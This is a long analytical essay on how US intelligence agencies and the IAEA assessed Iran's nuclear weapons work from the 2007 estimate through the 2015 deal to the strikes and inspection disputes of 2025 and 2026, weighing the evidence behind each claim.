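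The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate opened with the judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme but was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. The agencies had moderate-to-high confidence in the second part. They had high confidence that Iranian military organisations had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until late 2003, and that the halt had lasted at least several years, but only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council also had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme.

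A footnote to the first sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, the work of turning a design into a usable weapon, and secret uranium conversion and enrichment. It excluded Iran's declared conversion and enrichment, so the halt did not cover the centrifuges at Natanz, which the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily think that Iran had stopped the activity that most worried other governments.

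The estimate of how soon Iran could have a bomb had hardly changed since 2005. According to ODNI's published findings, Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, though the State Department's analysts thought this unlikely before 2013. In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study of the affair, Treverton (2013) criticises the agencies for not explaining that the supply of bomb material determines how fast a weapons programme can proceed, since engineers understand the design work well.

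The two judgments are logically compatible, because a government can want a bomb and still suspend work on it. But the agencies concluded that the halt suggested Iran was less determined than they had thought. In 2005, when they did not know that the design work had stopped, they should have been less confident about Iran's determination.

### The new information

Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, recalled that the June 2007 draft essentially repeated the 2005 judgment. He delayed the estimate so analysts could check significant new intelligence that had begun to arrive in the first half of the year. The journalist Gareth Porter, who interviewed former intelligence officials, reports that the CIA had unexpectedly obtained personal communications from suspected weapons specialists. Analysts interpreted these as evidence that the government had ended the programme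 in late 2003.

Private messages can be better evidence than official statements, because the people writing them have less reason to tailor them to a foreign audience. But Iran might have planted these messages, so the analysts checked for disinformation and wrote an annex on other explanations. The finished estimate was 140 pages long and had 1,500 source notes.

The public has seen only a few pages of the 2007 estimate. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, a retrospective from the side that produced the estimate, says that the underlying intelligence has been re-examined and supplemented several times since. Senior US intelligence officials also repeated the estimate's main conclusions until at least early 2012. This suggests that the analysts were careful, but outsiders still cannot tell how many separate sources supported the finding that Iran had halted its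 nuclear weapons program.

### Politicization in the opposite direction

After Iraq, President Bush's critics had accused the agencies of giving the White House what it wanted, and now his supporters accused them of sabotaging him. FPRI's *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008) described a "relentless guerrilla campaign" by analysts against the president's policies. John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the UN, argued that the agencies had either meant the first sentence to weaken American policy or failed to foresee that it would. Bush wondered whether they were trying so hard to avoid repeating their mistake on Iraq that they had underestimated Iran.

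The accusation of deliberate sabotage is weak. If Fingar's account is right, the same team had been ready to repeat the alarming judgment only months earlier. The agency heads who approved the estimate on 27 November also decided to keep it secret. They put the halt first because the new rules required analysts to draw attention to changed judgments. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, questioned two officials behind the estimate for several afternoons and was satisfied with their answers. Fingar and Hayden were defending their own work, but nobody has produced comparable evidence for a plot.

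Bolton's second charge has more merit. The estimate was written for officials who knew the subject, and Bush then published its key judgments on 3 December almost unchanged because he thought they would leak anyway. His administration had also used the earlier judgments to persuade other countries, so it had some duty to tell them about the change. Stephen Hadley, his national security adviser, called the result a "Greek tragedy" because he could not add the missing context without appearing to manipulate the intelligence, as officials had done with the 2002 White Paper.

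The publication gave foreign governments fairly good evidence of sincerity, because the finding hurt the policy of the people who released it. The evidence would have been better if those people had not expected the finding to leak anyway.

Critics also disputed the reason for the halt. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had acted mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. Henry Kissinger pointed out that American forces had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighbouring Iraq. The motive matters for policy because fear of invasion would fade as the United States became stuck in Iraq, whereas diplomats could keep up the scrutiny. In 2011 the IAEA reported information from member states that attributed the halt to worries about security in Iraq and neighbouring countries. That information fits Kissinger's explanation at least as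 well as the agencies' own. The agencies probably had less reason for high confidence about the motive than about the halt.

### What other governments did with the estimate

Governments used the parts of the estimate that suited them. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called it a "great victory". Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his government had no evidence of a weapons programme even before 2003. China's ambassador to the UN suggested that circumstances had changed and that the Security Council should take this into account. Britain and France wanted to keep up the pressure, and Britain argued that the estimate showed pressure worked. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003 but said it had apparently started again.

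Bruno (2007) reported in *A December Surprise on Iran Intelligence* that the estimate came out the same week Undersecretary of State Nicholas Burns was trying to win Chinese and European support for a third round of sanctions. Bush later wrote that momentum for the sanctions had faded. Phillips (2008) complained in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that the release had set back American efforts to contain Iran.

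The damage was limited, and the Security Council still adopted the third round of sanctions in March 2008. Russia and China voted in favour, and only Indonesia, a leading nonaligned state, abstained. The legal demand had always been that Iran stop enriching uranium, and nothing in the estimate indicated that it had. Other governments could therefore accept the finding that Iran had halted its weapons work and still vote for sanctions.

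Israel tried to add to the evidence as well as change how it was interpreted. According to Common Dreams (2012), citing the memoir of former IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei, Israel gave the agency documents after the estimate that were meant to show Iran had continued its weapons work. The documents described a secret detonator test and work as late as 2007 on a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb.

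### The "alleged studies"

The IAEA already had a larger and more disputed collection, which it called the "alleged studies" documentation. Common Dreams (2008) reported that US intelligence had acquired the files in 2004 from a source that was still unknown, and that most had allegedly come from a laptop stolen from an Iranian researcher. The IAEA learned of them in 2005. They amounted to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, engineering drawings, presentations and videos.

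The files described a process for making "green salt" (a uranium compound that can be processed into either metal or feedstock for enrichment), tests of high explosives and fast detonators, and a redesign of the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to carry a new spherical payload. Each could have had another purpose, but together they looked like work on a nuclear weapon.

Iran called the documents forgeries. In May 2008 it submitted a 117-page reply that focused on faults in their form and format, although it confirmed some names of people, places and organisations. It also complained that it had seen electronic versions but had not received the copies it needed to prove the forgery. In an *Introductory Statement* to the IAEA Board, ElBaradei acknowledged that much of the material existed only in electronic form and that the agency was "not authorized" to give Iran copies. In another statement,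 he called on the states that had supplied the material to let the agency share as much of it as possible.

The states that supplied the documents controlled their release. They probably feared that a full set would help Iran identify who had copied it. Many nonaligned governments thought it unfair to withhold the documents. A US cable published by WikiLeaks (2009) describes Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia supporting Iran at the IAEA board and criticising the suppliers for doing so.

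Iran had a fair complaint about procedure, but it could have answered more than it did. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2008) lists requests that did not depend on Iran having copies of the documents. The agency asked Iran to say which parts were true and which were false, to produce the originals of letters that Iran agreed existed, and to let inspectors meet people named in the files and visit three workshops. Iran replied that some answers would expose secrets about its missiles and conventional weapons. That may have been true, but without those answers inspectors could not test Iran's denial.

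The denial and the confirmed names did little to establish whether the files were genuine, because Iran would have denied real documents and a competent forger would have used real names. Some critics pointed out that the missile drawings showed a nose cone that Iran was already replacing. This is a reason to doubt the files but does not prove forgery, since a separate team might have been working from old drawings. The agency thought the files too detailed and consistent to dismiss. It could not examine paper or ink, so it had to judge them by whether their contents agreed with one another and with information from other sources.

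### The annex of November 2011

Until 2009 the IAEA was reluctant to draw conclusions in public. In September that year its *Recent Media Report on Iran* stated that the agency had "no concrete proof" of a past or present weapons programme. Yukiya Amano succeeded ElBaradei in December. Two years later the IAEA (2011) published a long annex on what it called possible military dimensions, and judged the underlying information "overall, credible". The two statements are compatible, since credible information can fall short of proof, but the emphasis had changed greatly.

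The agency also had information from more than ten member states, including purchasing records, financial documents and travel details. Inspectors had interviewed people involved, among them a leading member of the Khan network. The inspectors described an organisation called the AMAD Plan, run by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, that senior officials had stopped with a "halt order" in late 2003. Its staff then wrote up their results and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. The agency admitted that it knew much less about later years, but said that some relevant work might still be going on.

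Much of the annex followed the steps of building an implosion bomb, and inspectors looked for signs of each one. Explosives around a uranium core have to go off at almost the same time and squeeze it evenly, and a burst of neutrons then has to start the chain reaction. Engineers can test the explosives with another metal in place of the uranium and model the rest on computers.

| Subject | November 2011 | December 2015 |
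|---|---|---|
| Uranium for a secret supply | Project linked to a warhead | Process design flawed and of low quality |
| Fast detonators | Few non-nuclear uses | Relevant to a bomb, but other uses are growing |
| Multipoint initiation, which shapes the blast into an even inward shock | At least one large test in 2003 | Relevant to a bomb and a few other uses |
| Computer models of a bomb | Two states report work in 2008 and 2009 | Iran did such work before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but it was incomplete |
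| Neutron initiator | Work may have continued after 2004 | One sign of manufacture weaker than previously thought |
| Missile payload | Detailed studies in 2002 and 2003 | Two workshops exist and match the documents |

The missile evidence was one of the claim's strong points. Experts from states that had not supplied the documents helped the agency assess the payload, which was supposed to be able to explode high in the air. They ruled out every option except a nuclear one. Iran agreed in 2008 that the information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme, so the remaining dispute was about whether the documents were genuine.

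The annex did not name the states that supplied information, but a careful reader could count them. One state supplied both the design for multipoint initiation and the report of its large test. Two states reported the computer modelling, while one state reported the making of neutron sources and another reported their testing. The dimensions in the explosives reports matched those in the missile files. This match is good evidence if the two sets had separate origins, but if one intelligence service had assembled both, it would show only that the service had been consistent.

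Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former head of safeguards, found the military findings "particularly troubling", though he noted gaps in what inspectors knew. He thought the military side of the programme appeared to be continuing. Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who had led the agency's weapons inspections in Iraq, was far more sceptical. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reports that he called the agency's account of an explosives chamber "highly misleading".

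Kelley, in *IAEA: Most PMD Claims Groundless*, also criticises the agency for not explaining how it tested information from states hostile to Iran. He notes that the agency had exposed forged documents about Iraq but did not say whether it had used the same methods on the Iran material. He adds that companies have made millions of the fast detonators for mining, drilling and conventional weapons. In 2015 the agency partly conceded the point about detonators. It also left out its earlier statement that Iran had used tungsten to imitate a bomb core. Kelley considers tungsten a poor substitute for uranium.

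His most telling complaint concerns Marivan, the site near the Iraqi border where Iran had supposedly carried out the large explosives test. Iran offered to take inspectors there, but the agency declined because it considered other sites more important. A visit a decade after the alleged test might have found nothing, but declining the offer made it harder to tell whether the source was reliable.

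### The building at Parchin

The claim about the chamber became the best known in the annex. Member states said that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel vessel at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and constructed a building around it. The vessel was reportedly designed to contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. The agency matched it to a design published by a foreign expert, Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked in Iran from about 1996. Danilenko told inspectors that he had designed such a chamber to make tiny industrial diamonds.

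Inspectors visited Parchin twice in 2005 but chose other buildings. In February 2012 they asked to see the building said to house the chamber. Satellite pictures then showed Iran covering the building, replacing part of its roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. Amano and his deputy entered the building on 20 September 2015 and found no chamber.

Kelley (2015), in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, argues that the site never had such a chamber. It would have been about 19 metres long and weighed perhaps 200 tonnes, inside a block of reinforced concrete weighing another 700. He doubts that Iran could have built it in the months available, or taken it apart without the workers and lorries showing up in satellite images. He also argues that the experiments in question use no uranium, so Iran had little reason to contain them.

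These are serious engineering objections, and the agency never answered them in detail. Kelley's explanation of the building work is less convincing. He suggests Iran was testing what the agency could detect from space. A simpler explanation is that Iran was hiding something, though at a munitions complex this could have been conventional weapons work.

Iran's own explanation did not match the evidence either. Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples showed no trace of them. The samples did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to prove anything. New satellite pictures, which the agency did not publish, supported earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded only that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that the alterations had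 "seriously undermined" its ability to check.

An empty building in 2015 was therefore very weak evidence against the claim. If a ministry thought the claim had a 50 percent chance of being true, and inspectors had only a 5 percent chance of finding traces of a real chamber after Iran's alterations, finding none would lower the probability from 50 to 49 percent. If inspectors had searched the right building in 2005, with a 70 percent chance of finding a real chamber, finding none would have lowered the probability to 23 percent.

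### The final assessment

On 2 December 2015, Amano sent the IAEA board the agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). The agency concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, as "a coordinated effort". It found that some activities took place after 2003, but not as part of such an effort, and it had "no credible indications" of any after 2009. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills.

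The finding about 2009 removed the agency's suspicion, published four years earlier, that some work might be continuing. But finding no credible indications of work is weaker than finding that there was none. The next table compares the assessment with the American estimate of 2007.

| Question | US agencies, 2007 | IAEA, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Iran work on a bomb before late 2003? | Yes, under government direction (high confidence) | Yes, in a coordinated effort |
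| How far did it get? | No weapon (moderate-to-high confidence); published findings do not describe progress on design | No further than studies and some technical skills |
| Did the work stop? | Yes, for at least several years (high confidence) | The coordinated effort did, but some activities came later |
| Did it restart? | Not by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) | No coordinated effort after 2003, and no credible indications of any activity after 2009 |
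| Did Iran have a secret uranium supply? | Growing evidence of covert work, probably halted in 2003 | No sign of one beyond what Iran later declared |
| Why did it stop? | Mainly international pressure (high confidence) | No finding |
| Does Iran want a bomb? | Unknown; it is keeping the option open | No finding |

The two assessments differ mainly on the years after 2003. The IAEA found that Iran had modelled a nuclear device on computers between 2005 and 2009, which overlaps with the halt American agencies had reported. The agencies may have missed this work, or may not have counted a few unfinished calculations as a programme. They did say that Iran was doing other research that could be of limited use for weapons. The inspectors' findings do not support citing the 2007 estimate as evidence that all such work ended in 2003.

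The agreement about the halt is also less independent than it looks, because the IAEA's account of the 2003 halt order came from member states, possibly including the United States. The inspectors' own work is stronger confirmation. They visited two of the workshops named in the disputed documents and found that the equipment matched. Iran also confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved, but denied that they had formed a weapons programme.

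Inspection worked best on nuclear material. The agency found no credible sign that Iran had diverted any for weapons work. In 2011 it reported a discrepancy of 19.8 kilograms of uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory, which it later resolved by attributing it to measurement uncertainty. Kelley points out that the material had been under the agency's own seal for years. Bomb design was much harder to check because it mostly leaves behind documents, computer files and memories.

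Some of the physical evidence was also gone. Iran had cleared the Lavisan-Shian site in Tehran in late 2003 and early 2004, and said it was returning the land to the city. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran's leaders had given up the idea of a bomb or put it aside until conditions improved. Even a complete record of the work might not have shown which, because the leaders may not have decided. The IAEA (2018) restated its findings unchanged on 1 May 2018, the day after Israel presented documents seized from an Iranian nuclear archive.

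### The 2015 deal and the closing of the file

The investigation ended on a diplomatic timetable. On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. On the same day it signed a "road-map" with the IAEA that required written answers by August, meetings and visits by mid-October and a final assessment by 15 December. Before the inspectors had seen Iran's answers, the six powers committed in the nuclear agreement to propose a resolution to the IAEA's board "with a view to closing the issue".

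Iran therefore had to take part in the process, but it did not have to confess or even give convincing answers. When inspectors asked why it had developed fast detonators, for example, it had cited accidents with explosives, but the first five it listed did not fit the dates of the work. US Secretary of State John Kerry had said in June that Washington already had "absolute knowledge" of Iran's past military work and cared mainly about the future.

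The board adopted its resolution on 15 December, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015). Most nuclear sanctions ended in January 2016. The IAEA circulated Iran's written response as *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). Despite the politics, the agency's assessment contradicted Iran's claim that it had never had a coordinated programme. But governments closed the file because they wanted the agreement to go ahead, even though inspectors had not answered every question.

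In return for the end of sanctions, Iran accepted limits that inspectors could measure.

| Main limits and inspections | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than about 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all older models at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, and a stock of no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material | 15 years |
| No enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant near Qom | 15 years |
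| Monitoring of the production of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Additional Protocol | Applied voluntarily at first; Iran to seek ratification within 8 years |
| No computer models of bombs, multipoint explosive systems suited to them or explosively driven neutron sources | No end date |

The last row covers several of the activities in the 2011 annex. Iran could promise never to do these things and still not admit that it had done them before.

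The agreement also set a deadline for disputes like the one over Parchin. If inspectors wanted to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two sides had 14 days to settle it. A commission of the eight parties, including the European Union, then had 7 days to decide, with five votes needed, and Iran had 3 days to comply. The United States and the Europeans held five votes, so Russia and China could not block a decision against Iran. Critics said that 24 days was long enough to hide evidence. The worry was reasonable for explosives tests or computer work, but much less so for enrichment, because traces of uranium are very hard to remove.

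Sanctions could return through a procedure called snapback. Any party other than Iran could report serious non-compliance to the Security Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions would return. A permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution, but could not use its veto to protect Iran. The procedure was due to expire after ten years, in October 2025.

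Opponents of the deal argued that inspectors needed a full account from Iran of its past weapons work to know which people and workshops to watch. Such an account would have helped, but Iran had refused to give one for more than a decade, and insisting on it would probably have prevented an agreement. Limiting uranium was also more urgent than establishing the history of bomb design, because the supply of material determined how soon Iran could build a weapon. The history would matter more once those limits expired or either side abandoned them.

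## When assessments and the case for force part ways in Iran, 2018–2026

Israel reopened the file on Iran's nuclear program on 30 April 2018, when its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran. President Trump had less than two weeks to decide whether to stay in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Netanyahu wanted him to leave and said the agreement was "based on lies", according to the transcript in USIP's *Netanyahu* (2018). Trump withdrew the United States in May. Over the next eight years, political leaders and official assessments repeatedly disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb, and two wars left inspectors much less able to settle the question.

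### What the stolen archive added

Israel had taken about 55,000 pages and as many computer files, which its officials estimated was a fifth of the archive. It gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, and in January 2019 it briefed six researchers from Harvard. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), in *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, found the documents convincing because they were detailed and consistent with public information. But the group had no Farsi speakers or experts in authentication, and it could not tell whether the rest of the archive contained anything that helped Iran's case. Iran denied that the archive was genuine.

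If the documents are authentic, Iran had gone much further by 2003 than the IAEA concluded in 2015. A committee that included the president, Mohammad Khatami, had approved making nuclear weapons and testing one underground, and the plan called for five weapons. Engineers had finished a design and were preparing a tunnel at Parchin for shaping uranium metal. Israeli and American intelligence knew about the tunnel but had not connected it with nuclear work. Iran still lacked the enriched uranium for a weapon because it had hardly any centrifuges running.

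The archive also contains many photographs of the steel chamber at Parchin that Robert Kelley had argued never existed, so the states that reported it appear to have been right. The agency had judged that work after 2003 was not part of a coordinated effort, but according to the documents, the programme's leaders met to divide the remaining research into an open part and a secret one.

None of this showed what Iran was doing in 2018, because the documents largely stop in the mid-2000s. CNN (2018) reported that on the evening of the speech the White House said Iran "has" a secret nuclear weapons programme, then changed this to "had" within two hours. A US official quoted by Good Morning America blamed a clerical error and said the material described an effort from 1999 to 2003. The Week's *The White House corrects its statement on Iran's nuclear program* reports that Mike Pompeo, then head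 of the CIA, had told senators on 12 April that he had seen no evidence that Iran was breaking the agreement.

Netanyahu asked why Iran would catalogue and hide such files unless it meant to use them. It is fair to infer that Iran wanted to keep the option of a bomb, as American agencies had said in 2007. But Netanyahu also claimed that Iran had continued to expand its knowledge after 2015, and documents from the mid-2000s cannot support that. Israeli officials said about 70 percent of the old staff had moved to a defence organisation under the same director, but that information did not come from the archive.

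Another Israeli claim was easier to test. In September 2018 Netanyahu said Iran had kept leftover equipment and material in a second warehouse, at Turquzabad. Satellite images showed that Iran had removed a great deal from the site in the months after his April speech. Uranium particles remained, and Iran gave no credible explanation for them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2019), a Washington research group. Inspectors found processed uranium at all three undeclared sites they visited in 2019 and 2020 (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*). These findings support the Israeli account of Iran's past. But Netanyahu may have prompted Iran to clear the warehouse by publicising the archive before inspectors had seen the site.

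### Assessments before the strikes of June 2025

After the United States left the agreement, Iran gradually stopped observing its limits and removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. By May 2025 the agency had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran was also enriching uranium to 60 percent.

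In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. They judged that its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, though pressure on him to do so had probably grown. On 31 May the IAEA reported that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It had "no credible indications" of a current undeclared programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

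The IAEA's board nevertheless found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The resolution, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material. In a joint statement published by the UK government (2025), the four Western sponsors said the agency could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna had stressed in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes. Both statements could be true, because the board had found that Iran had not accounted for old material, not that it was building a bomb. Readers could easily have confused the two findings the next morning, when Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran.

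Netanyahu said on 13 June 2025 that Israel meant to "eliminate" Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. On 17 June Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. American bombers and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan four days later. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that neither country presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

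### How far the strikes set Iran back

Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. On 23 June the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated in an early classified assessment that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, and the assessment leaked the next day. It found that the entrance to Fordow had collapsed but the underground plant had survived. According to *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025), most of Iran's centrifuges were intact, and Iran had moved at least some of its enriched uranium before the attack. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Its press secretary argued that fourteen 30,000-pound bombs dropped perfectly on their targets meant "total obliteration", although accurate bombing does not establish what survived underground.

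| Date | Who | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | DIA | A few months | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| Late June | Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence | Years | Time to rebuild the three sites |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Delay to Iran's ability to make weapons |
| 29 June | Grossi | A matter of months | Time to resume some enrichment |
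| 2 July | Pentagon | One to two years | Delay to the nuclear programme |

Some of these estimates are compatible, since Iran could restart a few centrifuges within months and still need years to rebuild Natanz. Vice President JD Vance made "obliteration" easier to defend by redefining it to mean that Iran could neither enrich its 60 percent uranium further nor turn it into a weapon. By that definition, the United States could have obliterated the programme even if Iran still had enough of this uranium for about ten bombs.

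Later American estimates were closer to the DIA's. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could make a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they put the time at nine months to a year (Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026)). That is a delay of three to nine months. The DIA's director had lost his job well before Reuters published those figures.

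### The claim of a weapon within two weeks

On 27 February 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, or say where its enriched uranium was. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February. Oman, the mediator, reported "substantial progress", and technical talks were due the following week. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme.

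On 2 March Grossi said that the IAEA did not see "a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". The next day CNN asked him whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, and he answered "no". On 4 March Trump said that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not struck. American agencies had estimated that Iran would need about twenty times as long, even if it had decided to build a bomb. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, found no indication of such a decision in the agencies' annual threat assessment, published that month.

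Trump may have been thinking of an older figure. Before June 2025, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026). But a warhead would probably have taken up to six months, and the one-week figure depended on working enrichment plants, which Trump had been saying for eight months that he had obliterated.

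Gabbard told Congress on 18 March that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since. The first claim suited the White House, but the second undercut its case for the new war. The second is stronger evidence because Gabbard, who had dismissed analysts for contradicting the president, had little reason to invent it. Satellite images also suggested that Natanz and Fordow were not operating.

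Other officials gave different reasons for the war. One told reporters on the first day that Iran's conventional missiles were the short-term threat. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces. These may have been real reasons, but neither depends on Iran being two weeks away from a bomb.

The choice of targets also counts against Trump's claim that Iran was within a fortnight of a bomb. Grossi noted on 2 March that no nuclear facilities had been hit. This does not refute the claim, because General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, had reportedly told senators in 2025 that American bombs could not destroy the deepest storage at Isfahan.

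Outsiders could check some of the claims without secret intelligence. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, told reporters on 3 March that Iran had used a research reactor in Tehran as a pretext to stockpile uranium for weapons. The IAEA had recorded the fuel for that reactor in its May 2025 report. The fuel contained 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, enough to run the reactor for seven to eight years, and Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further. Witkoff also said that inspectors had been unable to work in Iran since the 2025 strikes, but they had visited the reactor site in December. Davenport, whose organisation opposed the war, took Witkoff's remarks from recordings and transcripts.

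Trump had also said that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States. U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iran could develop such a missile by 2035 if it chose to. In 1999 they had predicted one by 2015, so they too have overestimated Iran's pace.

### The case for acting without proof

Iran's capability was still alarming. Just before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of this material is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran had little civilian use for it, and had been making centrifuges for four years without international oversight.

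Proof of a decision to build a bomb might also come too late. Warhead work can take place in small workshops, and Iran had hidden an important part of its earlier programme for nearly two decades. If Iran had moved centrifuges to a small secret plant, it could quickly have enriched its 60 percent uranium to weapons grade, as Davenport herself said in 2025. By the time an intelligence agency noticed, the uranium might be beyond the reach of airstrikes. It is also only limited reassurance that inspectors see no weapons programme if Iran keeps them out of the most important sites.

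This argument is about capability, meaning what Iran could do if it tried. Whether Iran had decided to build a bomb (intention) and whether it was about to have one (imminence) are separate questions.

| | Before the June 2025 strikes | Before the February 2026 war |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A bomb in three to six months | A bomb in nine months to a year, if Iran could still use its uranium |
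| Intention | US agencies: no decision to build one, but growing pressure on Khamenei | US agencies: no sign of a decision |
| Imminence | No public evidence | No public evidence; Grossi rejected "days or weeks" |

A government could reasonably accept that Iran's capability was dangerous and its intentions uncertain, and still reject the two-week claim. Iran's capability was a good reason to demand inspections, control exports and limit its uranium. But to justify attacking before the next round of talks, Washington needed evidence that waiting even a few weeks was dangerous. The talks might have failed anyway. Iran had offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it at up to 20 percent with advanced centrifuges, and even Davenport thought the offer too permissive.

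The argument for prevention also depends on whether force reduces the danger. If a bomb would do twenty times as much harm as a war, the war has to lower the chance of a bomb by more than 5 percentage points to prevent more harm than it does, so a chance above 5 percent is not enough by itself. In 2026 the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb did not change after two months of war. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst quoted by Reuters, said that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably buried too deep for American bombs to reach.

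Supporters of the attacks point to other gains. Rubio argued that the damage to Iran's air defences would make it harder for Iran to protect a rush to build a bomb. David Albright, a former UN inspector, said that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure. The case for the June 2025 strikes is stronger than the case for the 2026 war, because the strikes appear to have delayed Iran by some months, though they also led to inspectors losing access.

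### Inspections since the strikes

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 1 July 2025. Inspectors later returned to the undamaged facilities and had visited all but one by February 2026, but Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. It had agreed with the agency on how to resume inspections there, but cancelled that agreement after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran in November 2025 (Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

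The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). It was the first referral of Iran in twenty years, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described it as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto new sanctions. The older UN sanctions had already returned in 2025.

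On 13 November the IAEA told its members that Iran would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack Iranian nuclear sites. The agency had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) still gives Iran's stock as 440.9 kilograms, but that was the amount on 13 June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can say how much of it is usable now.

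The agency was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has said that the 2025 strikes affected the plant, but inspectors cannot check this.

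The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran replied that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Iran's fear is reasonable, since the sites that American forces bombed in 2025 were under IAEA safeguards, but Iran is still legally bound to admit inspectors. A government hiding a weapons programme would give the same explanation, so other governments can learn little from it about what Iran is doing.

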